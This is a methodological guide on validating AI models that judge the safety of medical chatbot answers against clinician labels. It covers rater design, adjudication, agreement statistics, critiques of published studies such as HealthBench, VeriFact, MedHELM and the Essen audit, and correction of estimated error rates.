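Before recruiting anyone, the tester should write down the exact question clinicians will answer. If the question is "Is this reply safe?", each clinician has to decide whether safe means accurate, complete or unlikely to cause harm. A more precise question is whether a patient who followed the reply as written would face a serious risk that a careful clinician would have avoided. The tester also has to decide whether clinicians may consult the patient's record, and whether they give a pass-or-fail verdict or a severity grade.

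Studies often ask raters vague questions. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 studies in which people rated medical answers from language models. Depending on the study, "usefulness" meant relevance, completeness or clarity, and five studies did not define their criteria. Only 12 assessed whether an answer could cause harm. Some studies reported that raters interpreted the same criterion differently or could not distinguish neighbouring points on a scale. The review recommends giving an example for each score level and having raters practise first. The practice cases should be left out of the test, because the clinicians will have discussed them.

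The tester also has to choose how much text each verdict covers, because a sentence can contain one true claim and one false one, and a single label can't describe both. In *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025), clinicians checked hospital summaries against patients' records, both sentence by sentence and claim by claim. In summaries written by a language model, pairs of clinicians agreed on 88.5% of claims and 84.7% of sentences. In summaries written by people, they agreed on 73.3% of claims and 66.6% of sentences.

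### Choosing clinicians and cases

The clinicians should know the subject of the answers. For a chatbot that answers questions about medicines, the raters might be pharmacists and general practitioners, with a cardiologist for questions about anticoagulants. In 51 of the 71 studies that Yang and colleagues reviewed, all the raters were clinicians from a single specialty, and 22 studies had only one or two raters. Some studies also had clinicians rate how easily patients would understand a text, although patients could judge this better.

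There is little direct evidence that matching clinicians to replies in their own specialty improves the labels. Borgohain and Mariathas found that HealthBench physicians were no less likely to disagree when they graded replies in their own specialty. But Borgohain and Mariathas had to infer each physician's specialty from the questions that physician had graded, so their test could easily have missed a real effect.

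Two clinicians per case are enough to reveal disagreement, and three can produce a majority. Ideally, none has a stake in the result. In the VeriFact study, every clinician who labelled claims was also a co-author. Their labels could still be correct, but a hospital choosing a product should prefer labels from people who did not help to build it.

The cases should come from real use, because a judge's sensitivity and specificity depend on the mix of errors in the cases. The simplest method is to draw a random sample from the chatbot's logs. If unsafe answers are rare, the tester can sample more of the answers that seem risky, but must record how likely each answer was to be chosen so that the results can be weighted to reflect real use. A tester who picks cases because they seem interesting cannot make that correction.

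Invented cases avoid privacy problems, and a model can't have seen them during training. The company John Snow Labs gave the second reason for writing 500 new cases for *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)* (2025). But invented cases reflect their writers' ideas about what patients ask and how models fail. In the cardiovascular study, 25 of the 30 fictional patients were at high or very high risk, so the results may not hold for a clinic where most patients are healthier.

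### Collecting the verdicts

Each clinician should label the cases alone, in random order, before any discussion. If they talk first, a senior or confident colleague may sway the others. The labels would then reflect one person's opinion, and the tester could not measure how much the clinicians originally disagreed.

The clinicians should not see the judge's verdict, because it could anchor their own. They should not know who or what wrote the text either, since they may be harsher on a machine or kinder to a model they like. In the VeriFact study, clinicians saw one claim or sentence at a time, without the summary it came from, and did not know whether a person or a model had written it. Whole summaries could have revealed the author, because the model's were about half as long.

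A conflict of interest can remain even when raters don't know which model wrote each answer. In the John Snow Labs study, doctors compared the company's models with GPT-4o blind and preferred the company's smaller model 45% to 92% more often, depending on the criterion. The doctors could not favour a brand name, but the company had designed the cases and the criteria.

Clinicians also need a way to answer "cannot tell". Without it, they have to guess when information is missing, and a guess looks the same as a considered verdict in the data. This can penalise a model for caution. In the cardiovascular study, GPT-5 declined to classify patients whose notes did not give their smoking status, which the risk formula requires. The committee had assigned every patient a category, so the study counted these four responses as errors when it calculated accuracy.

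It helps to record why a clinician could not decide, because the tester can then add missing information to the case description or give the case to a clinician with the right expertise. The tester should report the number of undecided cases rather than drop them without mention, because they are likely to be harder than the rest.

### Settling disagreements and keeping the votes

The simplest way to combine verdicts is by majority vote. But a majority of clinicians, like a majority of AI judges, can miss subtle dangers more often than a single rater does. If three clinicians each independently have a 30% chance of noticing a subtle error, a majority will notice it only 22% of the time, while at least one will notice it 66% of the time.

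For a safety test, reviewing every answer that any clinician flagged is therefore better than letting two clinicians outvote the one who noticed a problem. The clinician who flagged an answer should give a reason, such as a drug interaction or an overlooked warning sign, so that the others can check it and remove mistaken flags. A random sample of the answers that everyone passed is also worth rereading, because about a third of the errors in this example get past all three clinicians.

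The original clinicians can settle disputes by discussion, as the cardiologists did, or the tester can bring in new ones. The first option is cheaper, but the most senior person may prevail. In Chung and colleagues' study, when three clinicians chose three different labels, two new clinicians labelled the claim independently. If those two also disagreed, they discussed it with a third until they reached a consensus.

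The tester should keep every original vote alongside the final label. Otherwise nobody can tell a unanimous verdict from a two-to-one split, calculate how often clinicians agreed, or apply a stricter rule later. *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) describes the current release of the VeriFact data, which includes individual votes, adjudicated labels and final labels for 13,070 claims and sentences.

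### HealthBench

HealthBench worked with 262 physicians, 186 of whom provided the 60,896 verdicts used to test how well a judge grades. Cases typically have only two verdicts, so there is often no majority when the physicians disagree.

The judge agreed with individual physicians about as much as the physicians agreed with one another. The measure was macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met" verdicts. In their review of 49 studies, Li and colleagues give ranges of 0.572 to 0.706 between judge and physician and 0.569 to 0.730 between physicians.

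This comparison is fair because it measures the judge against the same individual physicians in both cases, but it shows only that the judge resembles another physician. The physicians agreed only moderately. They marked 77% of criteria as met, so two independent verdicts at that rate would differ about 35% of the time. The physicians differed about 22% of the time, which corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.4. They also disagreed fairly often on some questions that matter for safety, splitting on 25.8% of cases about emergency referrals and 30.0% of cases about whether the chatbot should ask for more context.

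The physicians' individual strictness explained little of the variation in HealthBench, which is compatible with the wide range of kappas in the cardiovascular study. Two physicians can be equally strict, passing the same share of replies, and still often disagree about which ones should pass.

### VeriFact

VeriFact labels each claim in a summary "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Not Addressed" by the patient's record. HLTH's *Stanford’s VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026) reported that VeriFact agreed with clinicians 93.2% of the time, while the clinicians' highest agreement with one another was 88.5%. The two figures are not directly comparable, so they don't establish that VeriFact is better than a clinician.

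The top figures for VeriFact and for clinicians are hard to compare for two reasons. VeriFact's, which was 92.7% in the preprint, is for sentences, while the clinicians' is for single claims. VeriFact was also compared with the clinicians' final label, whereas the clinicians were compared with one another. A majority label varies less than any one person's verdict, so it is easier to agree with.

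The published figures allow a rough correction. With three clinicians per claim, each agrees with the majority on every unanimous claim and, on average, on two thirds of the claims that split two to one. Ignoring the few three-way splits, this gives

agreement with the majority = (1 + agreement between pairs) / 2

| Text in model-written summaries | Agreement between two clinicians | One clinician with the majority (estimated) | VeriFact with the final label |
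|---|---|---|---|
| Single claims | 88.5% | 94% | 88.8% |
| Sentences | 84.7% | 92% | 92.7% |

On this estimate, VeriFact looks about as good as a clinician on sentences and worse on single claims. The estimate favours the clinicians, because each one's own vote helps form the majority. A fairer test would compare the final label with the label given by a clinician who had no part in making it. Even so, the claim that VeriFact outperforms clinicians doesn't follow from the figures of 93.2% and 88.5%.

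*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) comes closer to such a test by comparing both the AI judges and a single physician with the majority vote of seven physicians. The task was to decide whether a summary contained a given fact. A jury of ten models reached a kappa of 0.81 (confidence interval 0.66 to 0.92), compared with 0.67 (0.49 to 0.83) for a single physician. The intervals overlap, and finding a stated fact is easier than deciding whether advice is safe.

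The VeriFact labels are also weakest for the claims that matter most. At least one clinician chose "Not Supported" for 3,402 of the 13,290 claims and sentences in the preprint. Pairs of clinicians agreed on these only about a third of the time, and the published figures imply that all three chose "Not Supported" in only about 6% of cases. The clinicians split three ways on 478 of the 3,402, and a majority vote settled the other 2,924 without further review. Some clinicians who spotted real errors were probably outvoted, and some sound claims probably received the wrong label. A judge's overall agreement with the labels can still look high, because most claims in the model-written summaries were supported and clinicians agreed on those.

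### MedHELM

*MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of 35 medical tests for language models. A jury of three models scores the open-ended answers. The researchers compared the jury's scores with clinicians' scores on 56 responses, using the intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect. The jury's agreement with clinicians was 0.47, and the clinicians' average agreement with one another was 0.43. The researchers take this as evidence that the jury can stand in for clinicians.

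The separate results for the two datasets, ACI-Bench (notes from doctor-patient conversations) and MEDIQA-QA (answers to patients' questions), show that the evidence is weak. The table also includes BERTScore, an automatic measure of how similar a response is to a reference text.

| Responses | Jury with clinicians | Clinicians with one another | BERTScore with clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
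| 31 from ACI-Bench | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| 25 from MEDIQA-QA | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.67 |

On ACI-Bench, the clinicians agreed with one another more than the jury agreed with them. Overall, the jury scored higher than the clinicians, 0.47 to 0.43, but the 95% interval for the jury's figure runs from 0.10 to 0.69, so that order is uncertain. BERTScore also scored slightly higher than the clinicians overall, although it measures only similarity and nobody would use it to decide whether a response was safe.

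The calculation also removes an important kind of error, because the researchers rescaled each rater's scores to have the same average and spread before comparing them. Rescaling is reasonable for testing whether raters rank responses similarly. But a jury that scored every response far too generously would not be penalized, and it would let through unsafe answers if the hospital set a fixed passing score.

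### Reference standards in regulated medicine

Makers of medical imaging software face a similar problem, because radiologists often disagree about scans. Where possible, they use a standard that doesn't depend on reading the scan. For software that marks suspected breast cancers, a biopsy can confirm a cancer. Doctors rarely biopsy patients whose scans look normal, so for those patients they use follow-up instead. If a year or more passes without a diagnosis, the patient probably did not have cancer when the scan was taken.

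Some findings have no such test, for example the exact outline of a tumour on a scan. In these cases, a panel of expert readers labels the scans without seeing the software's output, and the software's maker combines their labels using a rule fixed in advance.

An AI judge's verdicts can seldom be checked against a definitive test such as a biopsy. If a chatbot reassures a patient who turns out to be having a heart attack, follow-up can show that the advice was wrong. But a patient can take a dangerous combination of drugs and come to no harm, or follow sound advice and get worse. The safety of an answer depends on the risk it created, not on what happened to one patient. An expert panel is therefore usually the better reference standard for testing a judge, with follow-up as a useful check on diagnoses.

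Under the FDA's 2007 guidance on diagnostic tests, a test's maker should use a reference standard if one exists, on at least some patients and with a correction for the rest. If none exists, the maker should consider whether one can be constructed. The maker should compare the test with another method only if constructing a standard is impossible, and should then report percent agreement instead of sensitivity.

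The guidance concerns diagnostic tests, but the same order makes sense for AI judges. A developer who uses a panel that follows the steps above is trying to construct a reference standard, and can reasonably report the judge's sensitivity against it, provided the report describes the panel. With one clinician's labels, the developer should report only agreement with that clinician.

### Answers with more than one defensible verdict

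Adjudication assumes that each case has one right verdict, but competent clinicians sometimes reasonably differ. Suppose a chatbot tells someone with mild back pain to see a doctor if it lasts more than three weeks. One clinician might accept this advice and another might want the patient seen sooner. Discussion would produce a single label, but that label would not show that both verdicts were defensible.

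*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies how such cases affect the choice of a judge. It compares forced choice, where the rater must pick one option, with response set elicitation, where the rater selects every reasonable option. For a pass-or-fail question, adding a "maybe" option collects the same information as response set elicitation if raters know to choose it whenever both verdicts are reasonable. "Maybe" differs from "cannot tell", which means the rater lacks the information or expertise to decide.

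Forced choice mixes clinicians' opinions with the way they break ties. Leaving aside careless mistakes,

share who answer "unsafe" = share who find only "unsafe" reasonable + share who find both reasonable × how often those clinicians pick "unsafe"

Suppose 10% of clinicians think "unsafe" is the only reasonable label for a chatbot's answer, 50% think only "safe" is reasonable, and 40% think either is. If the 40% always give the chatbot the benefit of the doubt, 10% of all the clinicians will choose "unsafe". If they always err on the side of caution, 50% will, even though the clinicians' opinions of the answer are the same.

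This can lead a developer to choose the wrong judge. For example, a set of 100 replies might contain 70 that are clearly safe, 10 that are clearly unsafe and 20 that could reasonably be judged either way. Clinicians who have to pass or fail every reply might pass all 20 ambiguous ones.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| 70 clearly safe replies | Passes all | Passes all |
| 10 clearly unsafe replies | Flags all | Passes all |
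| 20 ambiguous replies | Flags all | Passes all |
| Agreement with forced-choice labels | 80% | 90% |
| Verdicts that clinicians consider reasonable | 100% | 90% |

Judge B has the higher agreement even though it misses every clearly unsafe reply. Judge A never gives an unreasonable verdict but loses 20 points because it breaks ties differently.

Guerdan and colleagues found a similar effect when they tested five commercial models as judges of toxic online comments. The judge chosen by the usual methods performed up to 34% worse than the one chosen when they allowed for several reasonable verdicts. The effect may be smaller or larger for medical answers. They also assume that all raters make careless mistakes at the same rate, which is doubtful for clinicians whose kappas range from 0.15 to 0.93.

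A hospital that collects all the reasonable verdicts still has to decide when to treat an answer as unsafe. It could require half of the clinicians to consider "unsafe" a reasonable verdict, or only a fifth if a mistake could be fatal. Guerdan and colleagues treat this cut-off as a policy decision, since statistics can't determine how much risk is acceptable.

Errors can also be mistaken for legitimate differences. In the cardiovascular study, a clinician who had misjudged a patient's risk might have called two categories reasonable when the formula supported only one. Asking clinicians for their reasons helps to distinguish errors from differences in judgment. If a calculation or a clear guideline settles a dispute between two clinicians, one of them was wrong. If they agree on the facts but differ on how much risk to accept, both verdicts may be defensible.

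### Whether disagreement limits a judge

Li and colleagues argue that legitimate disagreement between experts sets a fundamental limit on a judge's performance. They note that in HealthBench and MedHELM, judges agree with physicians about as well as physicians agree with one another. Across the studies they reviewed, agreement between judges and people was 0.82 to 0.93 for structured documentation but 0.47 to 0.71 for complex reasoning, although these ranges combine different measures of agreement.

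Disagreement among clinicians limits how often a judge can match any one of them, but this limit is usually higher than the rate at which clinicians agree with each other. If every case has a right answer and each clinician independently finds it 85% of the time, two clinicians agree on 74.5% of cases. A perfect judge would agree with one clinician on 85% of cases, with the majority of three on 94% and with the majority of seven on 99%. Here the limit comes from errors in the labels, and a larger panel raises the limit.

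If clinicians legitimately differ, a larger panel doesn't remove the disagreement. Suppose 70% of qualified clinicians would pass a reply and 30% would flag it. Two clinicians chosen at random agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A judge that passes the reply agrees with a randomly chosen clinician 70% of the time, which is the highest rate any judge can reach. The two figures are equal only when clinicians are evenly divided.

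The same reasoning gives a rough limit for HealthBench. Pairs of physicians agreed on about 78% of cases, so the best possible judge would agree with a randomly chosen physician on between 78% and 87% of cases. The limit is 78% if all the disagreement comes from cases that divide physicians evenly, and 87% if disagreement is equally likely in every case.

A tester can avoid much of this problem by reporting results on unanimous and divided cases separately. If several clinicians independently called a reply unsafe and the judge passed it, disagreement between experts doesn't explain the miss.

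## Reading a comparison between judge and clinicians

Reports comparing a judge's verdicts with clinicians' labels often give only one number, such as 93% agreement or a kappa of 0.85, as evidence that the judge agrees with clinicians. Two judges with the same number can differ greatly in how many unsafe answers they pass, so a reader also needs the figures used to calculate it.

### Typical figures

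Li and colleagues reviewed 134 studies and compared 13 of them on raw agreement between a judge and experts, finding a median of 0.83 and a range of 0.66 to 0.96. They compared 10 on kappa, with a median of 0.78 and a range of 0.59 to 0.88. These figures are encouraging, but each median covers fewer than a tenth of the reviewed studies, and teams whose judge did badly may be less likely to publish.

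Another 13 results are correlations, with a median of 0.69. A correlation shows whether the judge ranks answers as experts do, but a judge that scored every answer a full point too high could still have a perfect correlation.

A judge's agreement rate can depend more on how agreement is defined than on the judge itself. In one study in the review, a judge agreed with at least one expert on 83% of cases but with the majority of experts on only 51%. Matching at least one expert is very easy on a pass-or-fail question, because either verdict counts as correct whenever the experts disagree. If the experts disagree on 40% of cases, a judge that flips a coin will match at least one of them 70% of the time.

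### The table behind a kappa

The judge that Collaco and colleagues tested at Mayo Clinic is one of the clearest successes. It sorted patients' exchanges with a chatbot into four categories, based on whether the question was within the chatbot's scope and whether the chatbot handled it properly. It chose the same category as the physicians in 93.1% of cases (kappa 0.852). A hospital that mainly wants to find faulty answers needs a simpler table, which the study also provides (kappa 0.837).

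| | Physicians: faulty | Physicians: correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 322 | 50 | 372 |
| Judge passes | 35 | 878 | 913 |
| Total | 357 | 928 | 1,285 |

The judge flagged 90.2% of the faulty answers and passed 94.6% of the correct ones. About 87% of its flags were right, and 3.8% of the answers it passed were faulty. The judge and the chatbot both run on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they may share some errors. Shared errors don't inflate the result, because physicians labeled the answers and any such errors already count among the 35 faulty answers the judge passed.

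The table doesn't show how serious those misses were. The physicians' definition of a faulty answer covered wrong advice and missed emergencies, but also unnecessary emergency referrals and failures to answer because the chatbot had found no material. Missing one of these failures to answer is much less serious than missing a wrong instruction about a blood thinner, so a reader should look for a breakdown by severity. The 1,285 exchanges also came from only 112 patients. Exchanges with the same patient are not fully independent, so the published confidence intervals are probably a little too narrow.

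A confusion table can mislead if the judge helped select the cases. For *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* (2026), Bulla, Lavinsky and colleagues had an ophthalmologist and a trainee rate 640 chatbot answers, chosen so that the AI judges had marked about half of them inaccurate. This gives the raters more errors to examine, but the researchers warn that the sample doesn't reflect how common errors are.

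It can also distort sensitivity. In the 1,000-answer example, suppose clinicians read all 105 flagged answers and a random 105 of the 895 that the judge passed. On average, they would find only about 5 of the judge's 40 misses. Its measured sensitivity would then be about 92% (60 of 65) instead of 60%, unless the developer weights the results to allow for the selection.

### Coefficients that flatter a judge

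Kappa is only one way to correct for chance, and some of the alternatives produce much higher numbers from the same table. One of them is Gwet's AC1, which avoids kappa's tendency to fall when one verdict is rare. It uses the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement as

2 × q × (1 − q)

where q is the average of the two raters' flagging rates. In the 1,000-answer example, the judge that misses 40 of the 100 unsafe answers has a kappa of 0.54 but an AC1 of 0.90. A judge that never flags anything has a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of 0.89. AC1 is therefore almost useless for choosing a safety judge when unsafe answers are rare.

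Pakull and colleagues used AC1 when they tested judges on letters to cancer patients at University Hospital Essen. The median AC1 was high, about 0.84, but individual judges caught anywhere from 13% to 90% of serious errors. The judge that caught 90% had the lowest AC1, 0.52, because it also raised many false alarms. If one section in eight contained a serious error, those two figures would mean that it flagged about a third of the sections without one. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much time the hospital's staff have to check flags, which agreement coefficients don't measure.

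For graded scores, many studies use weights that give partial credit for near misses. With quadratic weights, the credit is

1 − (difference between the scores / largest possible difference)²

On a five-point scale, a score that is one point off gets partial credit of 1 − (1/4)² = 0.94. A judge that rates every summary one point too high therefore gets 94% credit before the correction for chance. As with the rescaled scores in MedHELM, this high figure hides a bias that matters when a hospital sets a fixed passing score.

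### What would change at Essen

The Essen audit also examined what would change if a hospital replaced its experts with a judge. It tested six open-weight models on four sets of German texts.

| Texts | Expert ratings | Format |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of 105 radiology, pathology and surgery reports | Three or four clinicians scored each on seven criteria | Pointwise |
| 97 summaries of nursing records | At least four raters scored each on ten criteria | Pointwise |
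| 35 pairs of discharge summaries, one written by a person and one by a model | Four clinicians chose the better one on five criteria | Pairwise |
| 710 sections of letters to cancer patients | Two oncologists marked errors | Pass or fail |

Each model judged with a plain prompt, with the detailed rules used to train the human raters, and with example judgments. The researchers also combined three of the models into a voting panel. They then picked one well-aligned judge per format and compared its decisions with the experts'.

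| Decision | Changed or missed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Score category | 57.2% | 48.5–64.8% |
| Winner of a pair | 41.7% | 26.9–58.4% |
| Major or critical error | 10.2% missed | 5–18% |

These figures describe only two of the six judges. GPT-OSS-120B made the decisions in the first two rows, and a large Qwen model made those in the third. A carelessly chosen judge could have performed far worse. MedGemma, which Google trained further on medical data, caught only 13% of the errors.

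A single clinician would also differ from the panel on some scores, so the 57.2% partly reflects ordinary disagreement. The audit also compared the judges' average errors with a human benchmark. On the nursing summaries, most judges were no further from the experts' median score than the benchmark was, but on the report summaries every judge was significantly further away.

The errors mostly went in one direction, which is more worrying because averaging over more texts doesn't remove such a bias. GPT-OSS-120B rated the report summaries 1.31 points too high for brevity and 0.66 points too high for accuracy, while it rated the nursing summaries 1.05 points too low for thoroughness. A developer can't correct this by subtracting a fixed amount for each criterion either, because the judge overrated the usefulness of the report summaries and underrated that of the nursing summaries.

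In the pairwise test, the clinicians preferred the human-written discharge summary in 84.6% of comparisons, the model-written one in 7.4%, and neither in the rest. The judge preferred the model-written one in 33.7% and never declared a tie. A hospital that used this judge to compare a model with its own doctors would greatly overrate the model. All the judges favored the model-written summaries more than the clinicians did, including judges from companies other than the one whose model wrote the summaries, so self-preference alone doesn't explain the difference. Swapping the order of the two summaries reversed 17% to 34% of the verdicts, depending on the judge.

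The prompts didn't solve these problems. Including the human raters' own rules in the prompt increased every model's average scoring error. Examples helped in the pairwise test, but no prompt improved any model in all three formats. The voting panel brought no clear gain. A validation result therefore applies to the prompt the researchers tested as well as to the model.

### Cases on which the experts agree

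Disagreement between experts doesn't excuse a judge's errors on cases where the experts are unanimous. The Essen audit reported those errors separately. In the scoring tests, the judges' scores diverged most from the experts' on the texts where all the experts agreed. Pakull and colleagues conclude that pooled figures give a false sense of safety.

The measure makes this finding look stronger than it is. The researchers used Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions of scores and runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If every expert gives a summary 4 points and the judge gives it 3, the divergence is 1. If half the experts give 4 and half give 3, the judge's 3 gives a divergence of only 0.31. The measure is stricter on unanimous cases by design, as the researchers acknowledge.

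In other results from the audit, however, the judges did better where the experts agreed more. Their average error in points was slightly smaller, and their accuracy in the pairwise test was much higher on pairs with moderate agreement than on the most disputed pairs. The audit therefore doesn't show that judges do worst on clear cases, but they still made errors on them, and those errors are the best ones for a developer to examine first.

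### One criterion at a time

An average over several criteria can also hide a failure on the one that matters. In *AI Consilium* (2026), Bokov, Panin and colleagues describe two recent studies that found large gaps between AI judges and clinicians. Williams and colleagues (2026) compared five AI judges with clinicians on eleven criteria. Even the best judge reproduced the clinicians' ratings on only some criteria, and combining judges into a jury helped little. Shi and colleagues (2026) collected ratings from more than 400 physicians on real, de-identified cases from several centres, which differed substantially from those of matched AI evaluators. Bokov's team concludes that a judge needs separate validation on every criterion.

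For example, the researchers' own judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored AI-written second opinions for difficult cases on a scale from 0 to 3. They tuned a separate instruction for each of nine criteria. On cases kept out of the tuning, the judge's scores differed from the physicians' by an average of 0.78 points. The average difference was 0.50 for the management plan, 0.63 for factual accuracy, 1.07 for safety and 1.67 for the final clinical conclusion.

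The judge's gap of 1.67 points on the conclusion is worse than if it had given every conclusion 1.5 points, which could never be more than 1.5 points off. The published error includes a penalty, presumably for verdicts without a usable score, so the judge's actual scores may be somewhat closer. Even so, readers can't tell from the 0.78 average that the judge was weakest on safety and on the conclusion.

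### The same verdict for different reasons

A judge and a clinician can also reach the same verdict because they find different faults in an answer. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied whether judges recognise medical answers that leave out something a patient needs. It tested Llama 3.3 70B, the medically trained OpenBioLLM 70B and GPT-5 Mini with three kinds of rubric, from a three-point scale to a checklist for each question.

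One dataset, MedExpert, contains 540 answers about pregnancy and young adults' mental health in which clinicians had marked any omissions. About a third of the answers lacked something important. The other is a selection of 1,281 HealthBench conversations, in which 77% of the answers counted as incomplete.

The study reports the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a judge scores a random complete answer above a random incomplete one. Chance is 0.5. The judges' AUCs ranged from 0.49 to 0.56 on MedExpert and from 0.50 to 0.66 on HealthBench, excluding one HealthBench test in which the judges used the checklists that had produced the labels. Clinicians using the judges' scores to catch 90% of the incomplete answers would still have had to read at least 90% of all the answers.

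F1 is as misleading here as in the tests with planted errors. Adding examples to GPT-5 Mini's prompt raised its F1 on HealthBench from 0.76 to 0.83, but its AUC fell from 0.66 to 0.62. Most of the answers were incomplete, so flagging every answer would have given an F1 of 0.87.

When the judge and the clinicians both called an answer incomplete, they cited the same omission in only 24.6% of cases. Their reasons partly overlapped in 45.2% and had nothing in common in 30.2%. For one answer about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician cited a missing warning about weights falling on the abdomen, while the judge cited a missing list of symptoms and conditions that should rule out exercise. A developer who revised the answer according to the judge's comments would still leave out the warning.

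The figures on reasons are less certain than those on verdicts, because GPT-5 Mini compared the explanations and was also one of the judges. The HealthBench labels come from GPT-4.1, which checked the answers against physicians' criteria, so they are not direct clinician verdicts. The MedExpert labels come from clinicians, and the judges did even worse on them. This fits Fox and colleagues' tests with planted errors, in which simple judges were also close to chance on omissions.

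### A fair human benchmark

A judge's agreement with clinicians is easier to interpret when compared with a clinician's agreement with the same standard. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) provides this comparison. Its benchmark, MedQADE, contains 3,800 German exam-style questions with one missing term, each answered by five language models. Ten physicians and nine AI judges, given the same instructions, marked the answers to 200 of the questions as correct or incorrect.

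Pairs of physicians had an average kappa of 0.612, while the best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.694 with the physicians' majority verdict. Because a majority is easier to agree with than an individual, the researchers also compared each physician with the majority of the other nine, which gave an average kappa of 0.709. The best judge's kappa of 0.694 (interval 0.619 to 0.754) was slightly below that. The worst judge, Gemma 3 4B, had a kappa of 0.327.

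The physicians and the judges could also decline to assess an answer if they lacked the expertise. The median physician did so for 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, the two judges closest to the physicians, never declined in 19,000 answers. The agreement figures leave out declined answers, so the physicians' 0.709 probably comes from slightly easier questions than the judge's 0.694.

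A judge that never declines to give a verdict may be as accurate as one that sometimes does, but it doesn't show the hospital which verdicts a physician should check. Declining more often would help only if the judge declined mainly on cases it would otherwise get wrong. A report should therefore give the share of cases on which the judge reached a verdict, along with its agreement with the clinicians on those cases.

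Philipp and colleagues also found that four of five judges passed their own answers 8 to 16 percentage points more often than judges from other model families did. They interpret this as bias towards a judge's own answers, but a judge that is lenient towards all models would produce the same gap. The analysis doesn't include the judges' leniency towards unrelated models, which would distinguish the two explanations.

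### The alternative annotator test

The intervals for Gemini 3 Flash and the physicians overlap, but that doesn't establish that the judge can take a physician's place. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) proposed a formal rule for this decision in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. It requires at least three people who have labelled the same cases, and it works as follows:

1. Leave out one clinician.
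2. For each case, calculate how many of the remaining clinicians agree with the judge and how many agree with the clinician who was left out.
3. Calculate the share of cases on which the judge does at least as well as that clinician (J), and the share on which the clinician does at least as well as the judge (C). Ties count towards both.
4. Test whether J is significantly greater than C − ε, where ε is an allowance for the judge being cheaper and faster.
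5. Repeat this for every clinician, with a correction for multiple tests. The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

The suggested allowance for experts is 0.2. Suppose three clinicians label 100 replies, and the judge gives the same verdict as Dr A on 84. Of the other 16, the remaining two clinicians both agree with Dr A on 10, both agree with the judge on 4, and split on 2. J is then 0.90 and C is 0.96. The gap of 0.06 is significantly smaller than 0.2, so the judge succeeds against Dr A. With an allowance of 0.1, the judge would fail, because the gap is not significantly smaller than 0.1 (p ≈ 0.14). The tester should therefore choose the allowance before seeing the results.

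This test is better than comparing two kappas by eye, because it checks whether the judge could replace a particular reviewer and takes chance into account. But it can fail badly when unsafe replies are rare. Suppose 10 of the 100 replies are unsafe and all three clinicians label every reply correctly. A judge that never flags anything matches them on the 90 safe replies, so J is 0.90, while C is 1.00. The gap of 0.10 is significantly smaller than 0.2, so the judge passes against all three clinicians.

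To prevent this, the tester can run the test separately on the replies that most clinicians called unsafe, or weight those replies more heavily. If half of the 100 replies were unsafe, the gap would be 0.50 and the same judge would fail.

The result also depends on the reviewers. The eight clinicians in the cardiovascular study differed widely in how well they matched the expert committee, and a judge could easily pass against the weaker ones. A judge that passes is an acceptable substitute for one of these reviewers on similar cases, but it may still fall below the standard that patients need.

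### Why some judges match clinicians and others do not

Part of the difference between the successes and the failures comes from the choice of measure. Croxford and colleagues' judge of English record summaries is often cited as a success, with a reliability of 0.818 against human raters and a median score difference of zero. Pakull and colleagues used adapted versions of the same rubric on German summaries, and their judges scored 0.62 to 0.87 on a weighted coefficient, which is not obviously worse. Yet one of the best-aligned judges changed more than half of the score categories. The two coefficients may not be directly comparable, but a judge can have high reliability and a median difference of zero and still give many wrong scores.

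Agreement also seems to depend heavily on the task. The Mayo Clinic judge received relevant extracts from approved guidance and followed a fixed sequence of decisions. The researchers had refined its prompt on 132 simulated questions labelled by physicians, then left it unchanged for the real patients. The MedQADE judges saw a reference answer and only had to assess a short term, but most of the judges in the completeness study had to infer what a good answer should have contained. Li and colleagues found the same pattern in their review. Judges generally did better on well-defined tasks with explicit rubrics than on open-ended ones, and agreement was 0.89 for checking facts in hospital summaries and 0.73 for rating mental-health counselling.

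A judge's agreement with clinicians depends on more than the choice of model. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a kappa of 0.837 with physicians at Mayo Clinic but only 0.595 in MedQADE. The prompts, reasoning settings and cases all differed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the cause. Language doesn't fully explain the difference either, since both MedQADE and the Essen audit used German.

According to Li and colleagues, no large controlled study has varied the judge's design while keeping the clinical task the same. Until one does, the best evidence for a particular use is a comparison of the judge with clinicians on the same kind of text and fault. For example, a hospital that wants to catch missing warnings in chatbot answers should give little weight to a judge's kappa on surgical questions unless the study separately reports how many omissions the judge caught.

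## Correcting and reporting results with a small clinician-labelled sample

A developer can compare the judge with clinicians on a small sample to estimate how often it misses unsafe answers and how often it flags safe ones. The developer can then use those error rates to correct the judge's count of unsafe answers across thousands that no clinician has seen. The correction changes only the estimated total, so the developer still won't know which of the passed answers are unsafe.

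### The Rogan–Gladen correction

A judge's flags are a mixture of correct flags and false alarms. If π is the true share of unsafe answers, the share that the judge flags, p, is

p = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for π gives

π = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for disease screening. In the 1,000-answer example, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.95, and it flags 10.5% of answers. The corrected rate is 0.055 / 0.55 = 10%, which matches the true rate.

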